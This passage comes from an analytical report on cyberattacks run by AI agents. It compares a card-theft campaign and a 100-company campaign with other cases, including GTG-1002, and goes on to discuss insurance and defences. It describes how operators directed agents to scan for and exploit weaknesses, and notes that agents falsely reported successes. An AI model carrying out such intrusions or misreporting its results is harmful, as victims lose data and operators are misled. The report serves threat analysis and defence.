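Sela bases the findings on three kinds of evidence. The strongest is what the team found on the staging server, including the stolen data and the tools used to take it. The second strongest is skimmers that the team confirmed on live websites, or that scanning services had recorded before someone removed them. The weakest is the agents' own reports and logs.

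The team checked a substantial part of the agents' claims against the other two kinds of evidence and found them accurate. It accepted claims it couldn't check this way if the logs supported them, for example with a server's response showing that a step had worked. This is reasonable, but the claims that are easiest to check may also be the ones most likely to be true. Anyone who opens the checkout page can see a skimmer, but an outsider can't see whether an agent looked around an internal system.

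The card theft is therefore the most certain part of the account, and the exact number of companies breached is less certain. Sela says his interim report may contain a few errors, but he expects the true size and impact to be larger than reported.

Gambit contacted many of the affected companies and worked with the Shadowserver Foundation and others to take down the thief's infrastructure. These efforts may not have stopped the thief. InternetUA, citing the internet services company Cloudflare, reports that the thief kept setting up new servers.

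### Whether one person ran both campaigns

The 100-company campaign began three days after Gambit's report. The card thief had just lost a server and might well have moved to new machines and carried on, so the Chinese-speaking operator could have been the same person. The table compares the published accounts of both campaigns.

| | Card-theft campaign | 100-company campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From July, still running on 22 September | From 25 September |
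| Instructions | In Chinese, typed during the attacks | In Chinese, apparently created largely by software |
| Known harnesses | Strix, Cairn and Hermes | Cairn |
| Model used in Cairn | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, probably including V4.1 Flash |
| Choice of shops | Preferably shops with their own software | Working shops in four countries, chosen by traffic |
| What researchers found | A staging server | 14 open control panels |
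| Known result | At least 600,000 stolen card records, and skimmers | Access at more than 100 companies, no confirmed card theft |

Neither company appears to have said that the same person ran both campaigns. Gambit published its report before the second campaign started, and it did not link the thief to any named group or country, according to Constantin. When Snorre Fagerland introduces AIA0001, he describes its language, hosting and targets without connecting it to Gambit's thief.

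Satter also treats the two as separate cases. He saw NorForge's report before publication, and a link to the theft of 600,000 cards would have made his story bigger, so NorForge probably hadn't told him of one. That doesn't rule out a connection, since the researchers may have lacked the evidence to claim one or may not have looked for one.

The shared harness and close dates partly result from how Fagerland found the second campaign, which makes them weaker evidence of a common operator. He searched for the Cairn harness because Gambit had named it, so anyone he found that way was bound to be using it. He also searched within days of Gambit's report, which made him likely to find campaigns running at about that time.

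The language, the model and the interest in online shops don't have this problem, but they are common. Cairn became known through a contest run by a Chinese company, so many of its early users probably write Chinese. DeepSeek's models are cheap and easy to get. Online shops attract any criminal who wants payment data.

Such matches are weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose twenty criminals were using Cairn against online shops that autumn, and one of them was the card thief. With no other information, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the thief. If ten of them write Chinese, a match in language raises the chance to 1 in 10. If eight of those ten use DeepSeek, a match in the model raises it only to 1 in 8.

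A later theft also shows that using the same tools and making the same careless mistakes is not enough to identify an attacker. ThreatRoundup reports that in November another operator aimed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate providers. SOCRadar believes with medium confidence that agents in Cairn then extracted the card data. This operator had also left a server open to the internet. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) also covers the case. SOCRadar has not attributed the theft to a known group, and nobody has shown that it was the work of the same person.

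The arguments against a common operator also have weaknesses. The machines differed, but criminals can rent new ones in minutes, and the card thief had good reason to. The results differed too, but Fagerland believes AIA0001 planned to make money from its access later, and the card thief had been at work since July. After a few more months, the second campaign might have looked much more like the first.

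The difference in how the two operators worked is a somewhat better argument that they were different people. The card thief read reports, asked questions and steered individual attacks, while AIA0001 seems to have sent its agents hundreds of automatic tasks and left them alone. The thief also had a system that was working well, with a scan before many of the attacks, and would have had little reason to abandon it. But Fagerland was looking at Cairn panels, so he might not have known if the operator was running Strix and Hermes on other password-protected machines.

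The open panels also count slightly against the same person having run both campaigns, because someone whose server had just been exposed in a public report would probably put a password on the next one. But a person who has made this mistake once may be careless, or may have missed the report.

According to Satter's article, another of the hackers Fagerland watched had stolen a trove of card data. That hacker seems a better match for the Cairn operation with English instructions that EconoTimes describes than for Gambit's thief, who wrote in Chinese. If that hacker was Gambit's thief, though, the Chinese-speaking operator was someone else.

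The same person may therefore have run both campaigns, but this is unproven, and it is safer to treat the two operators as different people. Gambit and NorForge could probably learn more by comparing their records, since Gambit has the thief's skimmers and server details and NorForge has AIA0001's targets and task texts. If the same skimmer appeared on shops from both lists, two criminals could still have bought it from one seller. A password for the thief's own server in the tasks on an AIA0001 panel would be much harder to explain as a coincidence.

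## How the campaign compares with other attacks run by AI agents

The campaign had more targets than any of five other documented attacks whose operators relied on AI agents. At least one of those attacks came earlier, and investigators found better evidence of stolen data in several of them.

### Five other cases

The earliest case is from September 2025, when Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

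In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who had four AI coding tools. The hacker let a DeepSeek agent search for vulnerable systems and attacked other systems by hand. On 3 September, the security company Hunt.io published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), about an operator with targets in several Asian countries.

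In October, one operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing program, to divide attacks among 44 agents. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, discovered the operator, whose targets were mostly Japanese, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

The last report, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors*, appeared on 12 November 2026. It covers a group that used Cairn, the same harness as in the 100-company campaign. The group's attacks are called "the semiconductor campaign" here because semiconductor and advanced manufacturing companies were the largest set of targets.

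| Case | Operator | Targets | Human role | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (reported November 2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 companies and government agencies | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A "handful" of breaches | The model maker's own records |
| Zhuhai hacker (July 2026) | One Chinese-speaking person | More than 460, by agent and by hand | Gave the agent its first task, did other attacks by hand | Agent: no breaches. By hand: data from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 other systems | Files and logs on an exposed server |
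| Hunt.io's operator (September 2026) | Chinese-speaking, sponsor unknown | Government, education and business systems in six countries | Set short objectives; later role unclear | 3 confirmed breaches | Five exposed directories, with stolen files |
| CyberStrikeAI operator (October 2026) | Unknown | At least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan | Unclear; the program automated most steps | No breach reported | An exposed server |
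| Semiconductor campaign (November 2026) | Chinese-speaking person or small team | At least 19 organisations | Named the target and goal, sometimes supplied background | Access or data at 10 organisations | Records of 25 operations |
| 100-company campaign (October 2026) | Chinese-speaking, one person or several | More than 1,200 sites | Chose targets and general tactics beforehand | Access at more than 100 companies | Open panels, some direct checks, four companies' replies |

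The reports did not appear in the same order as the attacks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that the semiconductor campaign ran in August and September, so most or all of it came before the attacks that Fagerland watched. By 25 September, other people had shown that Cairn could break into real organisations.

### Number of targets and success rates

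The operators had different numbers of targets partly because they had different goals. A spy who wants one chip maker's designs has few useful targets, but a card thief can use almost any shop with enough customers, so a list of 1,200 targets makes sense.

The Zhuhai hacker's agent chose its targets in another way. It started with a known flaw in one program and looked for machines that ran the program. It found 84 copies online but only one vulnerable version, whose settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten other families of software and chose a more widely used program with 25,209 copies in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked about 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but it couldn't break into those either.

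Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems generous, because an ordinary script can check version numbers just as fast. More impressively, the agent switched from its first approach to a better one, apparently without help.

In the semiconductor campaign, the attackers got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations (up to 53%), compared with about 8% of sites in the 100-company campaign. At the lower rate, 19 targets would have produced only one or two breaches, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

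The semiconductor attackers focused on fewer targets. They seem to have compared models and switched to a stronger version of DeepSeek when a weaker one failed to break into a target. Their targets may also have been easier in one respect, since a large organisation has many more systems than a typical shop and a weakness in any of them counts as a success. One of the ten results came from an open registration page connected with a defence-policy programme, which exposed about 500 user records. An attacker who wants lasting access to a shop's payment system has to get further than that.

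The 53% success rate is probably also a maximum. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers could not link some of the 25 operations to a specific target. If those were failed attacks on other organisations, the success rate was lower.

For GTG-1002, a "handful" of successes against about 30 targets might mean three to six, or 10% to 20%. The Zhuhai hacker had 14 confirmed successes against more than 460 targets, about 3%, and achieved all 14 by hand. These figures cannot show whether agents improved between 2025 and late 2026, because the targets, the models and the definition of success differed between cases.

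### What people still did

GTG-1002's operators approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to copy. Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work. In its example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes, mostly reading the findings and approving the next step.

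The 100-company campaign would still have been possible with such approvals. Two to ten minutes for each of 1,200 sites comes to 40 to 200 hours, which one hard-working person could just about manage in three weeks. The total would be lower if the failed attempts, which were the majority, produced nothing to approve. Attacks on this scale therefore need agents that can work alone for hours, but not necessarily without any supervision.

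Spies also have more reason than card thieves to supervise their AI agents. A mistake inside a ministry's network can expose an operation that took months to prepare, while a thief targeting 1,200 shops loses little if one of them notices.

In the semiconductor campaign, the attackers often typed only a domain name and a one-line goal. But one task, against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, included the addresses of the company's remote-access systems, group names and shared passwords for several sites. A working password lets an agent skip the hardest part of many break-ins. Zorz points out that someone must have gathered the passwords and other details beforehand.

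The Zhuhai hacker seems to have given the agent the most freedom. Unit 42 recovered only the initial instruction from the session it describes, though the hacker may have given others. The agent did not break into anything. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* contrasts this with the same hacker's manual attacks on a government body in Malaysia, which lasted several days and became more careful over time.

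TrendAI found a similar contrast among three exposed servers, though it found no evidence that the same person ran them. The Hacker News reports no successful break-in by the 44 CyberStrikeAI agents. On another of the servers, a person led the attacks with help from a language model. TrendAI found that this attacker had stolen land and business records, Windows passwords and email data after getting in through a mapping server that still had its default password.

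The agents in both Cairn campaigns did break in, so attackers do not always need a person in charge. The difference in results may come from how the agents searched. The Zhuhai hacker's agent began with a flaw and had to find a machine with exactly the right version and settings, whereas Cairn's agents began with an organisation and could use any weakness they found there, which gave them many more ways to succeed.

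### Motives and confirmed harm

The operator in the 100-company campaign apparently wanted access to payment systems in order to make money from it later, while GTG-1002 wanted intelligence. After some of its break-ins, GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Both campaigns therefore used agents partly to gain access for later use.

Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the semiconductor campaign also collected intelligence for China. Seven targets made semiconductors or other advanced products, or supplied companies that did. Three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society organisations. The targeting of an American teachers' union is harder to explain, though spies as well as criminals can use a membership list.

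The other motives are less clear. The operator Hunt.io described attacked the archives of a Taiwanese political party and Indonesia's foreign ministry, which looks like espionage. But the operator's most serious break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The Zhuhai hacker's agent also targeted Chinese systems. Someone working for the Chinese state would usually have little reason to do this, so both cases show why a Chinese-speaking hacker can't be assumed to work for the Chinese government.

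Hunt.io has some of the best evidence of harm, because its researchers found material from the Fengtai systems on the operator's servers. The material included 822 staff account records, encoded Windows passwords and a report on chronic disease containing patient information. The operator also got into a university's campus-card system and a Chinese education company's AI platform that stored students' conversations.

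In the semiconductor campaign, the harness logged access to more than one million member records at the teachers' union. A log entry is weaker evidence than a stolen file, but with this many records, the breach would matter even if the agents copied only some of them. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, cautiously describes the records as exposed rather than stolen.

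The attackers also overwrote a ballot document at an industry standards body while the ballot was open. Spies normally avoid changing anything, because a damaged document may lead someone to investigate. The agent may have been testing whether it could write to the file, in which case the damage resembles the loss of the bicycle shop's backups in the card-theft campaign.

The 100-company campaign has the most reported breaches of these cases but no confirmed theft of customer data. Anthropic says GTG-1002 took data from its victims, but Anthropic does not name them, so outsiders cannot ask them what they lost.

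### The dispute over "autonomous"

Fagerland told Reuters, in an article that Claims Journal republished, that "it's a new world now," meaning that agents can complete complex intrusions alone.

Other researchers use more careful words. In August, Joey Chen of Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, wrote about criminals who use agents to attack for money. ReversingLabs quotes Chen as calling their method "semiautonomous". Chen wrote two months before Fagerland's report appeared, but the word would suit most of the cases in the table.

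Anthropic called GTG-1002's operation the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", though the same report describes people approving the main steps. The word "largely" allows for this, but a reader who saw only the headline claim would probably imagine something closer to the 100-company campaign.

Part of the disagreement is about where an attack begins and ends. Fagerland's claim that the agent works by itself covers the period from when someone starts it until it finishes its run, and the evidence from the 100-company campaign supports that claim fairly well. People who stress human preparation are considering the whole operation, and they are also right, since the operator chose the shops and would have had to turn the access into money.

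A more serious objection is that agents report successes they haven't had. Anthropic found this in 2025 and called it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check every result. Hunt.io describes an agent in 2026 that claimed, without evidence, to have broken into a system. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the harness kept sending other agents to install web shells there, although the operator's written rules required agents to have reproducible results before they accepted a finding. Cairn's shared board can spread an error in the same way.

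False reports matter less to an operator with many targets. If ten of 110 reported successes were false, the operator would still have about 100 real ones and could identify the false ones by trying to use the access. A false report does much more damage to a spying operation when it concerns the one ministry the spy cares about. False reports are therefore a good reason to doubt exact counts and to think spies will keep supervising their agents, but they don't refute Fagerland's central claim. NorForge found real web shells on some of the attacked sites.

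Sceptics can also point out that everyone who published these findings has something to sell. Unit 42's July report recommends its parent company's security products, and Hunt.io's report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that Claude carried out sophisticated attacks advertises the model's ability but also shows that spies got past the company's safeguards.

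Unit 42's commercial interest doesn't make its findings false, and it stated clearly that the Zhuhai hacker's autonomous attacks had compromised nobody, a result that weakens its own case. Its conclusion that the attacks failed by a "narrow" margin is less convincing. Unit 42 reasons that only the targets' settings had stopped the agent, but one of those settings was a required login, which is among the most basic forms of protection. The agent scanned more than 50 further systems and found none without a required login.

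Anthropic's account is harder to test than Hunt.io's. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or include any technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other companies search their own records for the same attackers. Hunt.io published many such traces. Anthropic may have shared its own privately with the authorities and affected organisations, but the public has to rely largely on the company's word.

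### Old weaknesses and more attackers

Other sceptics accept that the agents work alone but doubt that they do anything new. In *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, Caruana (2026) discusses several incidents in which people said an AI tool had gone rogue, including one where an agent hacked a gym's website to move someone up the queue for a morning class. Caruana argues that AI is speeding up attacks by finding weaknesses that already exist. The article appeared on 28 September, three weeks before the campaign became public.

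TrendAI's researchers drew a similar conclusion from criminal attacks, writing that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Unit 42 also concluded from the semiconductor campaign that agents had increased the number and range of attacks but not their complexity.

The cases mostly support this. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The operator Hunt.io described used eight published flaws, including one from 2014. Most owners of the affected systems could have installed a fix within days. In the semiconductor campaign, the weaknesses included default passwords and old flaws with known fixes.

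Two examples suggest that agents can do more than try known weaknesses: the subtle flaw they reported finding in a big company's forgotten administration page, and the unfixed flaw in the medical imaging application. But two examples among more than a hundred break-ins don't show that agents often need to do more.

The security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) gives the best reason not to find this reassuring. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* describes the 2016 attack on the taxi company Uber, in which two criminals paid a programmer to test a list of leaked passwords automatically. More than 100,000 of them worked. The criminals sorted the companies by popularity, started with Uber and had used only one other set of passwords when police arrested them.

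Sanabria concludes that there were too many easy targets for the number of attackers. The other 100,000 or so logins were safe only because nobody had time to use them. If agents can do that work, the same old weaknesses become much more dangerous. Andy Piazza, who leads threat research at Unit 42, makes the same point about Cairn, telling Jones that automation lets attackers "hit more targets faster".

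This argument is limited because breaking in was only part of the Uber criminals' work. They also had to decide which company would pay and how to make it pay. Agents can search thousands of stolen files for something valuable, as GTG-1002's agents did, but nobody has shown that the operator who breached more than 100 companies earned anything from it. Attackers may now be limited less by the time it takes to break in than by the time it takes to use what they find.

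Fagerland and the sceptics disagree less than their wording suggests. Fagerland is impressed that AI agents now do the work, while the sceptics are unimpressed by the kind of weakness the agents find. These views are compatible, because a shop may have the same weaknesses it had five years ago, but attackers will miss far fewer of them.

### The cases researchers don't see

Researchers learned about most of these attacks because the operators had left systems exposed. Snorre Fagerland looked for panels without passwords. Hunt.io found one open directory and traced four others through an internet address they shared. TrendAI worked from three exposed servers. The known cases may therefore be a poor sample of all attacks by AI agents.

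The Zhuhai hacker took some precautions, such as deleting files after use. But the agent responded to one of the hacker's commands by starting a file server in the main folder instead of a separate one, which made everything visible to outsiders. Piazza told IT Brew that his team could read the hacker's settings and conversations with the models. Without the file server mistake, the team might never have known that an agent was involved.

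Skilled operators, including state hackers, are probably missing from the known cases, so those cases may understate what the best attackers can do with agents. Some skilled groups may also avoid agents because agents make mistakes like the one in this campaign.

Large operators, on the other hand, are probably overrepresented. If each control panel had an independent 10% chance of being left open and discovered, an operator with 14 panels would have a 77% chance of discovery, compared with 10% for an operator with one. The chances are probably not independent, since an operator is likely to set up every panel the same way, but operators with more machines and projects still have more opportunities to make a mistake. The 100-company campaign may therefore be much larger than a typical one.

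Evidence from exposed servers may also overstate the role of agents. Agents write down what they do, and in the Zhuhai case an agent caused the exposure. A hacker working by hand leaves fewer notes. Researchers who collect evidence from exposed servers will therefore find more detailed accounts of AI attacks than of ordinary ones, even if ordinary attacks are still more common.

Unit 42 learned a great deal about what the attackers in the semiconductor campaign had done, even though their Cairn panel had a login page, which is pictured in Zorz's article. That login page would have excluded the panel from Fagerland's study.

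How researchers search also affects which languages and countries appear. Four of the five comparison cases involve Chinese or Chinese-speaking operators, which may partly reflect where tools like Cairn are popular and which tools researchers look for. Satter mentions an August case in which Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. Someone who searched only for open Cairn panels would not have found them.

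Investigators can also find attackers without an open server, as Anthropic did when it discovered GTG-1002 through its own customers' activity. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The groups may not all be hackers, but the number suggests that a model maker sees many users who never appear on an exposed server, though it sees almost nothing of people who use only other companies' models.

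Some cases come from victims. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. Unit 42 investigated after the break-in and estimates that human teams would have needed around two weeks to do the same work. The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that AI agents had done the work. Extortionists gain by seeming powerful, so that statement needs support from the technical evidence. Victims also rarely call investigators about failed attacks, so a collection of such cases would overstate how often agents succeed.

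Comparing lists from different sources could give a rough idea of how many operators remain unseen. Suppose a model maker and a team that searches open servers each identify ten operators, and two appear on both lists. The model maker has found two of the team's ten, or 20%. If it has found the same share of all operators, there are about 50 in total. With five on both lists, the estimate would be 20. The true number would probably be higher in either case, because careless operators are more likely than careful ones to appear on both lists.

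At least one operator apparently came to the attention of two companies. OpenAI told Unit 42 that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the Zhuhai hacker. A proper comparison would need many more such matches, and the companies would first have to work out which of their labels refer to the same people. NorForge's AIA0001, Anthropic's GTG-1002 and Unit 42's CL-STA-1238, its name for the semiconductor attackers, come from three separate naming systems.

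## How insurers and security companies responded

Insurers warned repeatedly in 2026 about attacks by AI agents, but few if any seem to have commented publicly on the 100-company campaign. The insurance press, including Claims Journal and Beinsure, mostly repeated Reuters' reporting. Insurance Journal ran Satter's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents* (2026) on the day of publication. The Reuters text quotes nobody from the insurance industry.

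This isn't very surprising, because insurers learn about losses mainly from claims, and in October many victims had only just heard about the break-ins.

Two articles from the same week discuss AI-run attacks in general rather than these break-ins. On 20 October, *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reported the argument of the head of the cyber practice at the insurer HSB that such attacks should stay within ordinary cyber insurance. Two days later, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within a year. The clearest direct response from a security company is NorForge's advice that companies should test everything they have online.

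### Why many break-ins at once are a problem for insurers

An insurer sets its prices by how often losses occur, how much they cost and how many are likely to occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 online shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a break-in that costs $50,000. It can expect 100 claims a year, totaling $5 million, so it has to charge each shop $500 plus a share of its expenses and profit. If the break-ins are unrelated, the number of claims will stay between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20.

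If AI agents double the chance of a break-in, the insurer has to charge $1,000 instead. But policies usually run for a year, so it will collect the old price while paying the extra claims until customers renew.

Losses that occur together, which insurers call accumulation, are a harder problem. Suppose the same insurer has 50 claims in nine years out of ten and 550 in the tenth. The average is still 100, but the bad year costs $27.5 million, more than five times what the insurer collects for losses. The insurer has to hold more money in reserve or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and its customers pay for that too.

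One operator who attacks 1,200 sites in three weeks makes break-ins both more frequent and more likely to happen at the same time. The 100-company campaign is better evidence of greater frequency, because the agents searched each site separately and about eleven out of twelve attempts failed. The losses were probably small for the insurance industry. If a quarter of 100 victims had cyber insurance and each claimed $50,000, insurers would pay a total of $1.25 million, split among many companies.

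A weakness that thousands of companies share could cause much larger losses. Howard (2026), in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, gives the example of newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An operator with a working attack on such a flaw could send agents to every affected shop on a list before most owners installed the fix.

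Commentators had raised both concerns before the campaign. In July, Snape (2026) reported in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* that experts expected more claims. In September, Ford (2026) emphasized simultaneous losses in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*. Ford is vice president of engineering at CyberCube, which sells insurers models of this risk.

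The reinsurer Swiss Re went further in a study published on 25 September, coincidentally the day the campaign began. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, the company considers extreme cyber accumulation too large for private insurers to carry. Governments would then have to pay for the worst cases, which would benefit reinsurers like Swiss Re. The reasoning is still sound for an attack that disables a large part of the economy, but the breach of about a hundred websites was far smaller than that.

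### Falling prices and low take-up

Insurance prices don't yet reflect these warnings. Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) reports that cyber insurance rates had fallen about 5% so far in 2026, after a 13% fall in 2025. Cover that cost $1,000 at the end of 2024 would therefore cost about $830. Swiss Re still expects total premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027, so insurers must be selling more cover at lower prices.

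Lower premiums don't show that the danger is shrinking. The insurer Chubb found that large American businesses made 34% fewer cyber claims in 2025, but the average claim more than doubled, to over $4.4 million. These figures imply that the cost of claims per insured business rose by about a third or more. Recamara (2026) reports in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* that the rating agency Moody's also pointed out the mismatch between falling premiums and accelerating AI attacks.

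Insurers also have little history to base prices on. The FBI attributed nearly $893 million of losses to AI-driven incidents in 2025, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in cyber losses it recorded. The true share may be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or an agent attacked them.

On 16 November, Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reported a warning from the insurer Coalition that AI attacks could increase claims and cause premiums to rise again. Coalition was mainly concerned with email and payment fraud, so its warning offers little evidence about break-ins at online shops.

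Most small firms have no cyber insurance, though estimates of how many are insured vary widely. *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports estimates from the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer CFC. *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey by the insurer Travelers.

| Estimate from | Businesses counted | Share with cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Small firms in the UK and Europe | 8–10% |
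| Swiss Re | Small and mid-sized firms | 10–20% |
| CFC | Small and mid-sized firms in the US | 20–30% |
| Travelers | Small US firms that already buy business insurance | 50%, up from 43% a year earlier |

The Travelers figure is much higher because the survey left out firms with no business insurance. For the American shops in this campaign, CFC's range is probably the best guide. In *US small businesses buy cyber at triple the global rate*, Wood (2026) suggests that American firms buy more cyber insurance because more insurers compete for them, not because they understand the product better.

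About half of small businesses say nobody has ever offered them cyber insurance, according to Munich Re. Brokers earn little from selling it to small firms and risk being sued if they explain it badly. One broker told CFC's John Keebler that he had 60 to 90 seconds to present three to five options to a customer.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the businesses that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's of London, is writing a model policy in plain English. Every buyer would get help handling an incident, restoring systems and dealing with extortion. Cover for lost income and liability for stolen data would be optional. That keeps the basic policy cheap, but the optional cover is what a shop would probably need most after a card theft, when it may have to close its checkout and answer claims from customers or banks. The association plans a British version first, then American and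 European ones.

### Whether a policy covers an attack by AI agents

A shop with cyber insurance normally expects it to cover a break-in, whoever or whatever carried it out, but the growing number of exclusions for AI losses makes this less certain. RAND, an American research institute, studied the policy documents that insurers file with US regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, some insurers exclude AI losses and most don't mention them.

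RAND focused largely on what goes wrong when companies use AI themselves. A shop attacked by a stranger's agents may not use any AI, so an exclusion written for a faulty chatbot shouldn't affect its claim, but an exclusion for any loss "arising from" AI might. The insurer would then generally have to prove that an agent carried out the attack, which would usually be difficult. Outsiders know about the agents in this campaign mainly because the operator left the control panels open.

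HSB's position that cyber insurance should cover AI-powered attacks avoids this argument. It also seems the more practical rule, because an owner who has lost a week's sales shouldn't have to find out whether the intruder typed the commands or used an AI agent to run them.

Insurers haven't settled which policies cover which AI losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM listed an AI-related data breach among four possible kinds of loss but did not publicly assign any of them to a particular policy. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes insurers reconsidering what counts as a hack. Moody's sees a related problem in property and liability policies that don't mention cyberattacks, because insurers may have to pay for losses they didn't include in the price.

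### What security companies found

Satter's Reuters report cites a study by the security company Bitsight as evidence that criminals are taking up AI agents. Bitsight examined thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, so its study ended before the campaign began. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 67% rise in mentions of three topics combined: AI agents, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and hiding instructions in text an agent will read. Mentions of agents alone could have risen by more or less.

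Forum posts are a rough measure of what criminals do. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same period, but Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall. Discussion of AI could also have moved between forums.

Bitsight found that skilled criminals increasingly discussed open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which fits what Fagerland saw in Cairn. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to AI companies' models, and claimed it had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the number, and a "finding" may be only a possible weakness. Another seller offered access to a Chinese model, charging about a twentieth of the official price for text the model reads.

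Bitsight sells a service, described in *How AI-Powered Attackers Operate in 2026*, that monitors criminal forums and matches the discussion to a customer's systems. It benefits when companies worry about what criminals are saying. Its advice to look for leaked AI keys is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but following it mainly protects the owners of those keys and wouldn't have kept the agents out of an online shop.

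CrowdStrike sells software for detecting intruders, so it too stands to gain from its warning about low-skilled hackers. The campaign partly supports the warning, since the agents needed only a very short instruction. But the operator may not have been a beginner, since they also seem to have automated more than a thousand tasks.

In November, Google and its incident response business, Mandiant, reported an AI framework that attacked software flaws without human input. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that software makers had already fixed these flaws. Google also sells security services, but this finding supports installing updates, which owners can often do for free.

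### Defences for each stage of a break-in

When the agents found no weakness in a company's main site, they looked for its other sites. A company can prepare for this by listing every site that carries its name, including those that suppliers run, and closing the ones it no longer needs. SharkNinja's support site and the supplier's site that Cummins was investigating show why the list has to go beyond the main shop. IBM, which sells security products and consulting, estimates that about 15% of data breaches in 2026 began with a supplier. A small shop may be able to make the list in an afternoon, but getting a supplier to fix its site is harder, especially if the shop pays that supplier only $50 a month.

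Even forgotten administration pages need protection. In its *threat landscape report 2026* (2026), the security company Rapid7 said that 43.9% of the break-ins it investigated in 2025 began with a valid account that had no second login step, such as a code from a phone. Another 7.0% began with a service exposed to the internet. A second step is often free, but it might not have stopped the attack on the big company's forgotten page, because the weakness was in the page itself. It is safer to make such a page reachable only from the company's own network, but this can be awkward for a small shop whose outside developer also needs access.

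Faster updates would close many of the remaining openings. Exploited flaws accounted for 24.6% of Rapid7's incidents. The company, which sells tools for finding such flaws, also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws under attack had fallen from 8.5 to 5.0 days. That time depends on the government's speed as well as the attackers', but the drop still suggests that monthly updates are too slow for the most dangerous flaws. Updates can also break a shop's checkout, so a careful owner pays someone to test them first. Updates don't protect against unknown flaws or mistakes in a shop's custom software, which the operator of the card-theft campaign preferred to attack.

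The agents' long search for a weakness gives a shop some chance to notice them. Successful break-ins took about 23 hours on average, so an alert in the first hour would often leave most of a day to respond. But agents are hard to tell from customers and harmless scanners. If a system wrongly flagged one visit in a thousand, a shop with 6,600 visits a day would get nearly seven false alerts daily, or about 2,400 a year, and perhaps one real alert in that year. A large company can pay people to sort through the alerts, but a shop owner will soon stop reading them. Blocking suspicious visitors automatically takes less work but risks turning away customers.

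If the agents get in, a shop can detect a card skimmer by regularly comparing its checkout page with an approved copy. The evidence for this defence comes from the card-theft campaign that Sela investigated, since nobody has confirmed a skimmer in the 100-company campaign. The card industry's security standard requires many shops to check this page for changes at least weekly. Even so, a shop with 2,000 orders a month could lose the details of more than 450 cards between weekly checks. Daily checks would be better, but payment and advertising companies often change their code on the page, and someone has to decide which changes are harmless.

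Sela's general advice is to adopt a "resilience-first mentality", which means preparing to recover from a break-in as well as trying to prevent one. The bicycle shop's deleted backups support this advice. His call for a "security stack that matches the AI speed" is less helpful because it doesn't tell a shop owner what to buy.

### Why small shops find this hard to afford

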